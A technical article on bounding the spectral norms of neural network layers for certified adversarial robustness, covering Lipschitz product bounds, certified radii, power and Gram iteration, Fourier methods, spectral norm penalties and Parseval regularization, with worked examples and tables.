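# Limiting the spectral norm of neural network layers: spectral normalization, Parseval regularization and weight rescaling

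## Layer norms, Lipschitz bounds and robustness certificates

A neural network classifier gives an input, such as the pixel values of an image, a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes a person would hardly notice could make image classifiers err. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many defences followed. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe how these defences commonly work against existing attacks until a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens them.

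A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no change below a stated size can alter the network's prediction, whatever method an attacker uses. One way to obtain such proofs with little computation is to limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. For a linear layer, the greatest possible amplification is called the spectral norm. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several ways to keep the spectral norm small during training, which differ in how strictly they control it and in how else they affect the layer.

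### Singular values and the spectral norm

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias. If the input changes by δ, the output changes by Wδ, because the bias cancels in the difference between the two outputs. How much the layer can amplify a change therefore depends only on how long Wδ can be relative to δ, where length is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

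The singular value decomposition answers it. Any matrix is a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the vectors v are perpendicular input directions of length one, the vectors u are perpendicular output directions of length one, and the numbers σ, the singular values, are never negative. A change along v₁ comes out along u₁, σ₁ times as long, and likewise for every other pair. A change in a mixed direction comes out stretched by some factor no greater than the largest singular value. That largest value is the spectral norm, written ‖W‖.

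The matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values 2 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 2. It maps the change (1, 0) to a vector of length 2 and the change (0, 1) to one of length 0.5. The change (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, becomes (1.2, 0.4), which has length about 1.26. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, is also linear, so it corresponds to a very large matrix and the same definition applies.

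### Lipschitz constants and why they multiply

The Lipschitz constant extends the idea of greatest amplification to functions that are not linear. For a function f it is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. For a linear layer it equals the spectral norm. For a differentiable function there is an equivalent description in terms of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, which gives the function's effect on very small changes near one point. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere, as Khromov and Singh (2023) set out in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. Evaluating the Jacobian at a sample of inputs therefore gives a lower bound on L. A certificate needs an upper bound.

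A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. To see why, suppose f has constant L₁ and g, applied to the output of f, has constant L₂. The distance between f(x) and f(x′) is at most L₁‖x − x′‖, and g multiplies that distance by at most L₂, so the composition has a constant of at most L₂ · L₁. Repeating the argument for each further layer gives the product bound for the whole network.

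The nonlinear steps between the linear layers also contribute to the bound. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1 and it leaves the product unchanged. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants of other activation functions, including 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. Twelve GELU steps in a row would multiply the bound by more than four. Where a network adds two branches, their constants add, so a residual block, which adds its input to the output of some inner function φ, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ. Batch normalization rescales each channel by a fixed factor after training, and it contributes the largest of those factors to the product. Dot-product self-attention, the core of transformer models, has no finite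 constant over all inputs, so the product rule cannot cover it unless the layer is changed.

The product is only an upper bound. If the example matrix above is followed by one that halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, the two together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 4. People still use the product because the norm of each layer is easy to estimate, while computing the true constant of a network is NP-hard and in practice infeasible for large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but warns that it can be far too conservative.

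### The certified radius

Let F(x) be the vector of scores, y the predicted class and M the margin, meaning the score of y minus the score of the runner-up. Let L be any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F. When an attacker adds δ to the input, the scores change by a vector d of length at most L‖δ‖.

For the prediction to switch to another class j, the lead of y over j has to vanish, and that lead was at least M to begin with. The attacker wants the score of y to fall and the score of j to rise, but both movements draw on the same limited length. The best split is an even one, in which y falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and j rises by L‖δ‖/√2. The squares of the two movements then add up to exactly (L‖δ‖)², and the lead shrinks by their sum, √2 · L‖δ‖. No other split does more damage. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

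‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L),

and the right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the result in this form. A cruder argument would let each of the two scores move by the full L‖δ‖ at once. It puts 2 in place of √2 and gives away almost 30 per cent of the radius for nothing. The factor does depend on how one measures length. If the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel or score, the two scores no longer share a budget, and in the general theorem that Brau and colleagues state, the factor becomes 2.

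A network with three linear layers of spectral norms 2, 1.5 and 1, with ReLU between them, has a product bound of L = 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3. If the top score for an image exceeds the runner-up by 1.2, the certified radius is 1.2 / (√2 × 3), or about 0.28. On a 28-by-28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker could then shift every pixel by 0.01, or a single pixel by 0.28, without changing the prediction.

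Treating the last layer separately often gives a larger certified radius. If w_y and w_j are the rows of its weight matrix that produce the scores for classes y and j, the lead of y over j can change by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the change in the layer's input. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this bound in their experiments. The resulting radius is never smaller than the one from the general formula, because ‖w_y − w_j‖ cannot exceed √2 times the layer's spectral norm. In the three-layer example, the first two layers have a combined bound of 3. If the rows for the top two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the radius against the second class rises from 0.28 to 0.4. The certified radius for the image is the smallest of these radii over all rival classes.

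A certificate guarantees only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout a ball around the input, even if that prediction is wrong. The usual measure of success is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a stated size.

### Why ordinary training leaves the bound too large

The idea of bounding a network through its layers dates from the work that introduced the term "adversarial example". In it, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 793,000, and with that L even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000009. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples,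 but a large one does not show that they exist. They suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training but, as Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) remark in *Parseval Networks*, supplied neither an algorithm nor an experiment.

Much of the product bound's size comes from depth, since each additional layer with a norm above one increases the product. For ResNet50, which has about fifty layers, Khromov and Singh found a bound on the order of 10²⁷ before training. Training then tends to increase the bound. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, and larger weights easily widen them. In a small network with 256 units per hidden layer, Khromov and Singh saw the product bound grow 66-fold over training. It grew similarly with a squared-error loss, so cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation.

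A larger L does not necessarily weaken the certificate, because the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying the last layer of the three-layer example by ten, bias included, raises L from 3 to 30 and the margin from 1.2 to 12, so the radius is still 0.28. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, found that the product of norms grows during standard training, but that the product divided by the margin falls. The ratio of margin to L may well improve during training, then, but it starts far too low for a useful certificate, and the ordinary loss does not raise it enough.

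Tsuzuku and colleagues measured a median certified radius of 0.012 on a small convolutional network trained in the usual way, enough to cover a change of one brightness level in several pixels. An attack found adversarial changes with a median size of 0.97, about eighty times larger. Part of this gap comes from looseness in the product bound. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains that this looseness arises because each layer's constant depends only on the direction that the layer stretches most.

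### Penalties, caps and orthogonal layers

Shrinking the weights after training does not improve the certificates. In a ReLU network, one can divide each weight matrix by its norm and adjust the biases to match. This reduces the product bound to 1, but it shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so every certified radius is unchanged. The limit has to apply during training, so that training finds weights that separate the classes well under that constraint. There are three ways to impose such a limit.

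A penalty adds a term to the training loss or makes a small correction after each step. The simplest version, due to Yoshida and Miyato, adds a multiple of the squared spectral norm of every layer. Training can still produce a large norm if this lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty. A hard cap prevents the norm from exceeding a set limit. Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced to stabilize the training of image generators, divides the weight matrix by its spectral norm each time the network uses it. The Lipschitz Constant Constraint method checks each matrix after every update and rescales it only if its norm exceeds a threshold. Orthogonality is the strictest constraint, since it sets every singular value to one. Most methods achieve it by building the weight matrix from a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix.

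Cisse and colleagues' Parseval regularization uses a penalty to push a layer toward orthogonality. It penalizes the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. For a square matrix, this penalty is the sum of (σ² − 1)² over all the singular values. The table shows what each method does to a layer whose singular values are 3, 1 and 0.2.

| Method | Kind | Effect on 3, 1 and 0.2 | Guaranteed limit on the norm |
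|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm penalty | Penalty | Pushes 3 down; puts no pressure on 1 or 0.2 | None |
| Parseval regularization | Penalty | Pulls 3 down and 0.2 up, both towards 1 | None |
| Spectral normalization | Hard cap | 1, 0.33 and 0.07 | 1 |
| Rescaling above a threshold of 2 | Hard cap | 2, 0.67 and 0.13 | 2 |
| Orthogonal layer | Orthogonality | 1, 1 and 1 | 1 |

The word "soft" is confusing here because it can mean two things. It can mean that training can violate the constraint, which is true of both penalties in the table, or that the constraint limits only the largest singular value and leaves the others free to take any smaller value. Spectral normalization is soft only in the second sense. It keeps the norm from exceeding one, provided the computed norm is accurate, but the division also scales down the small singular values along with the large one. Parseval regularization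 is soft only in the first sense, because it pushes every singular value toward a target without guaranteeing that any of them reaches it.

Accounts of Parseval networks disagree on whether the penalty guarantees a spectral norm of at most one. Luo and colleagues write that it does. Brau and colleagues hold that the few correction steps practical in training bring the matrix close to orthogonality without strictly limiting its norm. The evidence favours the second account, since Cisse and colleagues themselves measured singular values "tightly concentrated around 1" in trained networks, which allows for values slightly above one. Small excesses compound across layers, so twenty-eight layers with a norm of 1.01 each have a product bound of 1.32, and at 1.05 each the bound is 3.9. Anyone who certified a network with the larger bound assuming L = 1 would claim radii almost four times as large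 as the product bound justifies.

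## Computing the spectral norm of a dense or convolutional layer

Most ways of limiting a layer's spectral norm start by computing it, usually at every training step. A full singular value decomposition gives the exact value, but it is slow. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) timed it at 1.47 seconds on one GPU for a 2,000-by-1,000 matrix, and training takes many thousands of steps. Convolutional layers add a second difficulty because their equivalent matrices are usually too large to store.

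### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the direction that a matrix stretches most by multiplying a vector by the matrix again and again. It starts from a random vector v of length one and repeats two steps:

u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖, then v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖.

The length of Wv serves as the current estimate of the spectral norm.

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples any vector along (1, 1) and preserves the length of any vector along (1, −1), so its singular values are 3 and 1. Starting from v = (1, 0), the product Wv is (2, 1), and its length, 2.236, is the first estimate of the spectral norm. Multiplying Wv by the transpose of W gives (5, 4), and rescaling that to length one gives the new v, (0.78, 0.62). The length of the new Wv is the second estimate, 2.984. Another round gives v = (0.716, 0.698) and an estimate of 2.9998.

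The starting vector was an equal mix of the two singular directions. Each round multiplies the part along (1, 1) by 3² and the part along (1, −1) by 1², so the ratio of the second part to the first falls to 1/9 after one round and 1/81 after two. In general, each round multiplies this ratio by (σ₂/σ₁)². If the two largest singular values were 3 and 2.9, that factor would be 0.93, and halving the ratio would take about ten rounds.

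Slow convergence does little harm with only these two singular values, since the estimate already lies between 2.9 and 3. Large matrices are harder because a random starting vector has only a small component along the top direction, and hundreds of singular values are only slightly smaller than the largest. Delattre and colleagues ran the method on 100 random 2,000-by-1,000 matrices. The estimate was on average 3.3 per cent too low after ten rounds and 0.14 per cent too low after 100. Some runs needed 5,000 rounds to converge fully.

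Power iteration that stops early always underestimates the spectral norm, because a matrix cannot stretch a unit vector to a length greater than that norm, as Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. Dividing a matrix by an estimate that is 3.3 per cent too low leaves it with a norm of 1.034. These excesses multiply across layers, so a certificate that assumes each layer has a norm of 1 can be false.

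Running hundreds of rounds of power iteration at every training step would be slow. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato et al., 2018) avoids this by storing one vector per layer and using it to start the next step's iteration. A single training step changes the weights only slightly, so the direction that the layer stretches most also moves only slightly, and the last step's vector is a good starting point. Miyato et al. found one round per step sufficient.

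The stored vector can become inaccurate when the weights change quickly, and it can stay near the wrong direction for a while. In the small example, starting at (1, −1) would always give an estimate of 1, because W maps that vector to itself. A random start has zero probability of lying exactly along such a direction. But if a second direction's singular value becomes the largest during training, the stored vector may be almost perpendicular to that direction and need many iterations to align with it. The weights are fixed after training, so one can then run many iterations or compute a full decomposition.

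### The reshaped kernel and the layer it defines

The kernel of a convolutional layer with c_in input channels and c_out output channels contains a k-by-k grid of weights for every pair of input and output channels. Yoshida and Miyato, and later Miyato and colleagues, rearranged the kernel into a matrix R with one row per output channel and c_in·k² columns, and took the spectral norm of R. This is convenient because R is small and ordinary power iteration works on it directly.

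However, R describes only how the layer turns one patch of the image into one output pixel. The layer applies R to every patch, and the patches overlap. Let W be the large matrix that represents the whole layer, and let x_p be the patch around position p. The output at p has length at most ‖R‖ · ‖x_p‖. Squaring these lengths and adding them over all positions gives

‖Wx‖² ≤ ‖R‖² · Σ ‖x_p‖² ≤ ‖R‖² · k² · ‖x‖²,

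because each input pixel belongs to at most k² patches when the kernel moves one pixel at a time. In the other direction, consider an image that is zero outside a single patch and matches R's most-stretched direction inside it. At least one of its output pixels has length ‖R‖ times that of the image. Together,

‖R‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ≤ k‖R‖.

For a 3-by-3 kernel, the layer's norm is therefore between one and three times the reshaped norm. Single-channel kernels can reach both ends of this range.

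Every entry of the first kernel is 1/3, so the kernel reshaped into a row of nine numbers has norm 1. On an image of constant brightness, each output pixel away from the edges is the sum of nine equal values divided by three, which is three times the input. The norm of the layer is 3, but normalizing the reshaped kernel would divide it by 1 and change nothing. Ten such layers in a row would amplify a constant image by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, while the product of the reshaped norms would still be 1.

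The second kernel has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, so the output equals the input. Its reshaped norm and true norm are both 1, but the safe bound of three times the reshaped norm is 3. Dividing the kernel by this bound keeps the layer's norm below 1 but shrinks every signal to a third of its size. After ten such layers, the signal is 59,049 times smaller than necessary.

Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that stride and padding affect the true norm, but write that the answer differs only by "some predefined K". The factor actually depends on the weights, as the two kernels illustrate, so no fixed constant can correct for it. Gouk and colleagues compared the true norm with that of the reshaped kernel for randomly chosen single filters and found very different values every time. The difference may matter little for Miyato and colleagues, who wanted to keep the training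 of an image generator stable. However, their check on the stored vector measured the norm of the reshaped kernel, not the true norm. The measured norm stayed within 0.05 of the target of 1 in most layers, and strayed by more than 0.1 in two layers early in training.

### Power iteration through the convolution

A convolutional layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and a 3-by-3 kernel has 36,864 weights, but on a grid of 56 by 56 pixels its matrix W has about 40 billion entries. Power iteration requires only the products Wv and Wᵀu, so W never has to be built. Gouk and colleagues compute Wv by applying the convolution to an image-shaped array v, and Wᵀu by applying the transposed convolution, which training already uses to backpropagate gradients through the layer. These operations account for stride and padding automatically. The extra work is small compared with processing a full batch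 because only one array passes through the layer.

For the kernel with every entry 1/3, starting from a single bright pixel gives 1, 2.47 and 2.70 as the first three estimates. The first equals the reshaped norm, and the later ones rise towards 3 as the pattern spreads across the image. The rise slows because a large image has many smooth patterns that the layer amplifies almost as much as a constant one.

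Power iteration still approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) compared its estimates with the true norm for layers with up to 32 channels on 32-by-32 inputs, which are small enough to build the full matrix and decompose it directly. The estimates were still too low after 100 rounds. Each round also takes more computation as the image or the kernel grows.

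### Exact norms by Fourier transform

At the edge of an image, the kernel extends past the last pixel, so the layer must fill in the missing values. Zero padding uses zeros. Circular padding wraps the image around, so that the first column follows the last. Circular padding is less common but much easier to analyse.

With wrapping, a convolution treats every spatial frequency separately. A wave pattern in a single-channel image comes out as the same wave, only scaled and shifted. With several channels, the layer mixes them at each frequency through a small matrix of size c_out by c_in. For an n-by-n image, the matrix at frequency (a, b) is

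K̂(a, b) = Σ K(r, s) · e^(−2πi(ar + bs)/n),

where K(r, s) holds the kernel weights at position (r, s) for all pairs of channels. The singular values of the layer are those of the n² small matrices taken together, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest of them.

We can check both kernels from the previous example this way. For the kernel with every entry 1/3, the scaling factor at frequency (a, b) is (1/3) · (1 + 2cos(2πa/n)) · (1 + 2cos(2πb/n)). Its maximum is 3, at frequency zero, which corresponds to a constant image. The identity kernel scales every frequency by 1.

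Sedghi, Gupta and Long turned this into an algorithm that applies a fast Fourier transform to the kernel and then a singular value decomposition to each small matrix. It computes every singular value of the layer exactly. It takes roughly n⁴ times less computation than decomposing W directly, or about a million times less for a 32-by-32 image, but it is still too slow for training. Delattre and colleagues measured 185 seconds for one pass over the convolutions of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier.

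### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues' own method, Gram iteration, approaches the norm from above. It replaces W by its Gram matrix WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of those of W, and then does the same to the result. After s rounds, each singular value σ has become σ to the power 2ˢ, and the largest dwarfs the rest. The method then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can never be smaller than the largest one. Taking the 2ˢ-th root returns the result to the original scale:

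‖W‖ ≤ (σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p = 2ˢ⁺¹.

For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the Frobenius norm is √10, so the bound before any squaring is 3.162. The Gram matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and lowers the bound to 3.009. The next Gram matrix has rows (41, 40) and (40, 41) and gives 3.00006. The entries grow so fast that they would soon overflow, so the algorithm divides by the Frobenius norm in each round and keeps a running total of the logarithms of these divisors. It uses this total to restore the scale at the end, since the result would otherwise no longer bound the spectral norm.

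A round of Gram iteration multiplies two matrices, which takes more work than the matrix-vector product in a round of power iteration. The extra work is worthwhile because each round of Gram iteration doubles the exponent p. The table gives Delattre and colleagues' averages for the 2,000-by-1,000 random matrices.

| Method | Error relative to the true norm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | −3.3% | 1.1 ms |
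| Power iteration, 100 rounds | −0.14% | 10 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 rounds | −0.0002% | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 rounds | +0.0007% | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration, 12 rounds | +0.0000000004% | 2.1 ms |
| Singular value decomposition | reference | 1,470 ms |

The advantage should narrow for very large matrices, although the same paper reports otherwise. It reports a time of 0.004 seconds for ten rounds of Gram iteration on a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix. A single product of two such matrices takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, so no single GPU could come close to computing ten of them in that time. The timer probably stopped when the program had issued the instructions, before the GPU had finished them.

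Gram iteration converges most slowly when many singular values are equal. With m equal values, the bound exceeds the norm by a factor of m^(1/p). For an orthogonal layer with 512 channels, the bound is 5 per cent too high after six rounds and 0.3 per cent too high after ten. Layers that training has pushed towards orthogonality come close to this case. A certificate that uses the bound is still valid, because the bound is never below the true norm.

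For a convolution with circular padding, the method applies the Fourier transform first, runs Gram iteration on all n² small matrices in parallel, and takes the largest bound. The next table compares it with four alternatives on two networks trained on ImageNet, using the Lipschitz bound for the whole network divided by the bound from 100 rounds of power iteration through the convolutions. One alternative, from Singla and colleagues, computes the norms of four reshapings of the kernel and keeps the smallest. Another uses the theory of Toeplitz matrices, which describe convolutions with zero padding. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, calls the resulting bound "both tight and easy to compute".

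| Method | ResNet18: relative bound | Time | ResNet50: relative bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration through the convolution | 1 | 0.71 s | 1 | 1.49 s |
| Gram iteration, 7 rounds | 1.47 | 0.04 s | 1.68 | 0.10 s |
| Exact Fourier method | 1.47 | 185 s | 1.67 | 377 s |
| Four reshapings | 88 | 0.50 s | 3,338 | 1.05 s |
| Toeplitz bound | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.04 s | 7 × 10³¹ | 0.05 s |

The Toeplitz bound is easy to compute but loose on these layers. For the last convolution of ResNet18 it gives 57.3, where the exact Fourier value is 7.5. Delattre and colleagues note that it is precise only for layers with a single input or output channel. The four reshapings give much closer values, with errors mostly between 10 and 60 per cent per layer, but these errors multiply across layers. The result can also fall below the true norm, because the method uses power iteration to compute its four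 norms. For one layer it returned 2.03, although power iteration had already reached 2.05.

The choice of method also affects training. Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on every convolution whose estimated norm exceeded 1. All the norms ended at the target with Gram iteration, but some reached 1.1 with the four reshapings. The Toeplitz bound overestimated the norms, so the penalty reduced some layers' norms too much, which lowered accuracy.

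| Method used in the penalty | Test accuracy | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.32% | 11.4 s |
| Gram iteration | 93.48% | 31.9 s |
| Four reshapings | 93.29% | 38.4 s |
| Power iteration through the convolution | 93.27% | 95.0 s |
| Toeplitz bound | 90.66% | 37.4 s |
| Exact Fourier method | not completed | 6,750 s |

The top four rows differ in accuracy by about as much as repeated runs do, so the timings are more informative. Gram iteration nearly triples the time per epoch on these small images. On ImageNet, where each training step already takes much longer, it added only 5 per cent, from 746 to 782 seconds. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Ordinary automatic differentiation through six rounds of Gram iteration used 9.8 gigabytes on ResNet18, and an explicit formula for the gradient cut this to 4.3.

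### Zero padding and circular padding

Networks usually pad with zeros, while the Fourier methods assume circular padding. For the kernel with every entry 1/3, the norm with circular padding is 3 at any image size. Zero padding lowers it to 2.98 on a 32-by-32 image and 2.76 on an 8-by-8 one, because a constant image loses part of its output at the edges.

The circular norm can be smaller than the zero-padded norm. One example is the kernel with 1/9 in the centre, 4/9 in each corner and −2/9 in the other four places. It amplifies a checkerboard pattern most, by 25/9, or about 2.78. A checkerboard does not fit on a wrapped 3-by-3 image, because squares of the same colour would be adjacent where the edges meet, and the circular norm for that image size is 1. With zero padding the edges do not meet, and the norm is 1.63.

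The same thing happens on a smaller scale in real networks. For the convolutions of ResNet18, Delattre and colleagues found that circular and zero padding gave values within 1 per cent of each other. Their table lists one layer with a circular bound of 4.39 and a zero-padding value of 4.41 from power iteration, although they describe the bound as always the higher of the two. Power iteration cannot overestimate the norm, so 4.39 is too low for that layer with the zero padding the network uses.

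The 2024 paper offers two remedies. One is to multiply the circular bound by a correction factor. For a 3-by-3 kernel on an n-by-n image, the factor is

(1/(1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ), with α = 2ᵗ/n,

where t is one more than the number of squarings. At n = 224 and t = 5 it adds 0.5 per cent. Delattre and colleagues use the same factor to extend a bound from a small image to a larger one, which saves computing thousands of small matrices. But the α in their formula appears to be half of what the proof requires, and the checkerboard kernel provides a counterexample. With t = 1, the formula turns the circular norm of 1 on a 3-by-3 image into a bound of 1.73 for every larger image, yet on a 6-by-6 image the norm is 2.78. Doubling α agrees with the lemma that the proof cites, and at n = 224 it raises the correction only to 1.1 per cent. For small images the correction is much larger, which is a drawback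 in the later layers of a network, where the grid may be only seven pixels wide.

The other remedy works on the kernel directly and needs no Fourier transform. Apart from edge effects, the Gram matrix of a convolution is also a convolution, and its kernel is found by sliding the original kernel over itself. Repeating this step enlarges a 3-by-3 kernel to 5 by 5, then 9 by 9, and to 129 by 129 after six rounds. The method then sums the absolute values of the entries for each input channel, takes the largest sum, and extracts the appropriate root. After any number of rounds, the result is an upper bound on the spectral norm with zero padding. For the kernel of thirds and the identity kernel, one round gives 3 and 1 respectively. The bound does not depend on image size, so it stays at 3 on the 8-by-8 image, where the true norm is 2.76. In the comparison with fully built matrices, this method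 was the most accurate of those Delattre and colleagues tested.

### Layers with a norm known in advance

Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, avoid most of this work by changing the layer. They use circulant matrices, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Multiplying by such a matrix is a one-dimensional convolution with circular padding, which scales each frequency of the input's Fourier transform by a number. Margaryan and Hamelryck store and train these numbers directly, so the spectral norm can be computed exactly, without iteration, as the largest absolute value among them. A layer with several channels has a small matrix at each frequency instead of a single number, so finding its norm again requires computing the largest singular value of each matrix.

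However, a circulant layer is much less flexible than a dense one, since a square circulant matrix of width d has d free parameters and a dense one has d². This did not hurt accuracy when Margaryan and Hamelryck classified CIFAR-10 images from 2,048 features extracted by a fixed, pretrained network. A circulant layer followed by a linear classifier reached 97.1 per cent with 22,528 weights, the same accuracy as a dense alternative with 65,856, and it had a much smaller Lipschitz bound and larger certified radii. Those radii apply to changes in the features, and they can be translated to changes in pixels only if one also bounds the feature-extracting network's Lipschitz constant.

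In a small vision transformer, circulant layers raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.5 to 71.6 per cent with a third fewer parameters. Knowing these layers' exact norms does not certify the network, because dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

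## Penalizing the norm: spectral norm regularization and Parseval networks

The spectral norm penalty and Parseval regularization both date from 2017. The penalty requires an estimate of each layer's spectral norm at every training step, but Parseval regularization never computes the norm.

### The spectral norm penalty

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add this term to the classification loss:

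(λ/2) · (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + … ),

with one squared spectral norm per layer and a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty.

Training needs the gradient of this term. Let u and v be the unit left and right singular vectors for a layer's largest singular value σ, so that σ = uᵀWv. Changing W by a small matrix E changes σ by approximately uᵀEv, so the gradient of σ is uvᵀ and the gradient of σ²/2 is σuvᵀ. Yoshida and Miyato estimate σ, u and v with one round of power iteration per training step, starting from a stored vector, and add λσuvᵀ to the layer's gradient.

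At a learning rate of η, the extra term multiplies the largest singular value by 1 − ηλ and leaves the others unchanged. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, two of the settings in the paper, each step reduces the largest value by 0.1 per cent, ignoring momentum. Once that value falls to the level of the second largest, the two alternate as the largest and the penalty lowers both. Over time, this brings the largest singular values closer together.

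Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, instead penalizes the sum of the squares of all the singular values. It shrinks them all by the same proportion, including small ones that don't affect the Lipschitz bound. In a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, training without a penalty produced a highly skewed spectrum of singular values. Weight decay lowered the spectrum but left it skewed, while the spectral norm penalty flattened it.

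Yoshida and Miyato wanted better accuracy on new images, not resistance to adversarial attacks. They were particularly interested in large batches, which let many GPUs share the work but usually lower test accuracy. The table gives their test accuracies as percentages.

| Network and data | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Adversarial training | Spectral norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
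| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 69.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
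| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 69.7 |

With large batches, the penalty gave the best result in all four settings. With small batches, it did about as well as weight decay, better in two settings and worse in two. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in most settings. For DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with large batches, the gap was 5.1 points with the penalty and 11.1 with weight decay. With small batches, the same network and dataset had a larger gap with the penalty (9.5 points) than with weight decay (8.0), although Yoshida and Miyato write that STL-10 was the only exception.

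To explain the improvement, Yoshida and Miyato measured how strongly the loss reacted to small changes in the input. As the gap between training and test accuracy widened during training, this sensitivity grew on test images but fell on training images. The result supports their view that sensitivity and poor generalization go together, but it is little evidence of robustness because they did not attack the networks or compute a Lipschitz bound. For convolutions, they penalized the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel, not the layer's true norm.

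### Orthonormal rows and the correction step

Cisse and colleagues designed Parseval networks to be robust. They wanted every hidden layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most one, but considered it impractical to compute the largest singular value during training. They chose instead to keep the rows of each weight matrix orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to one another and of length one. Every singular value of such a matrix equals one, so there is no need to compute the norm.

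The rows must point in different directions as well as have limited length. A matrix with 100 identical rows of length one has a spectral norm of 10, because a unit input along the shared direction produces an output with 100 entries of one, which has length 10.

For a layer with no more outputs than inputs, orthonormal rows mean that WWᵀ = I. The networks take their name from Parseval tight frames, which extend orthogonal matrices to rectangular shapes. The penalty is

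(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, WᵀW cannot equal the identity, so the penalty never reaches zero. Replacing WᵀW with WWᵀ removes the surplus, but the surplus is a constant, so both versions have the same gradient.

Minimizing the penalty fully after every training step would restore orthonormality, but it would be slow and could move the weights far from where the classification loss had just put them. Cisse and colleagues instead take a single step down the penalty's gradient:

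W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The penalty's true gradient is twice the one stated in "Parseval Networks", but this factor of two changes only the meaning of β. "Parseval Networks" applies the penalty's gradient step after the ordinary update, and the size of this step does not depend on the learning rate.

### From the correction step to the Björck iteration

The singular value decomposition shows what the correction does. If W is a sum of terms σuvᵀ, then WWᵀW is the sum of the terms σ³uvᵀ, with the same vectors. The correction therefore leaves all the singular vectors in place and changes each singular value separately:

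σ → (1 + β)σ − βσ³.

A value of one stays at one. Smaller positive values rise, because σ is then larger than σ³, and larger values fall.

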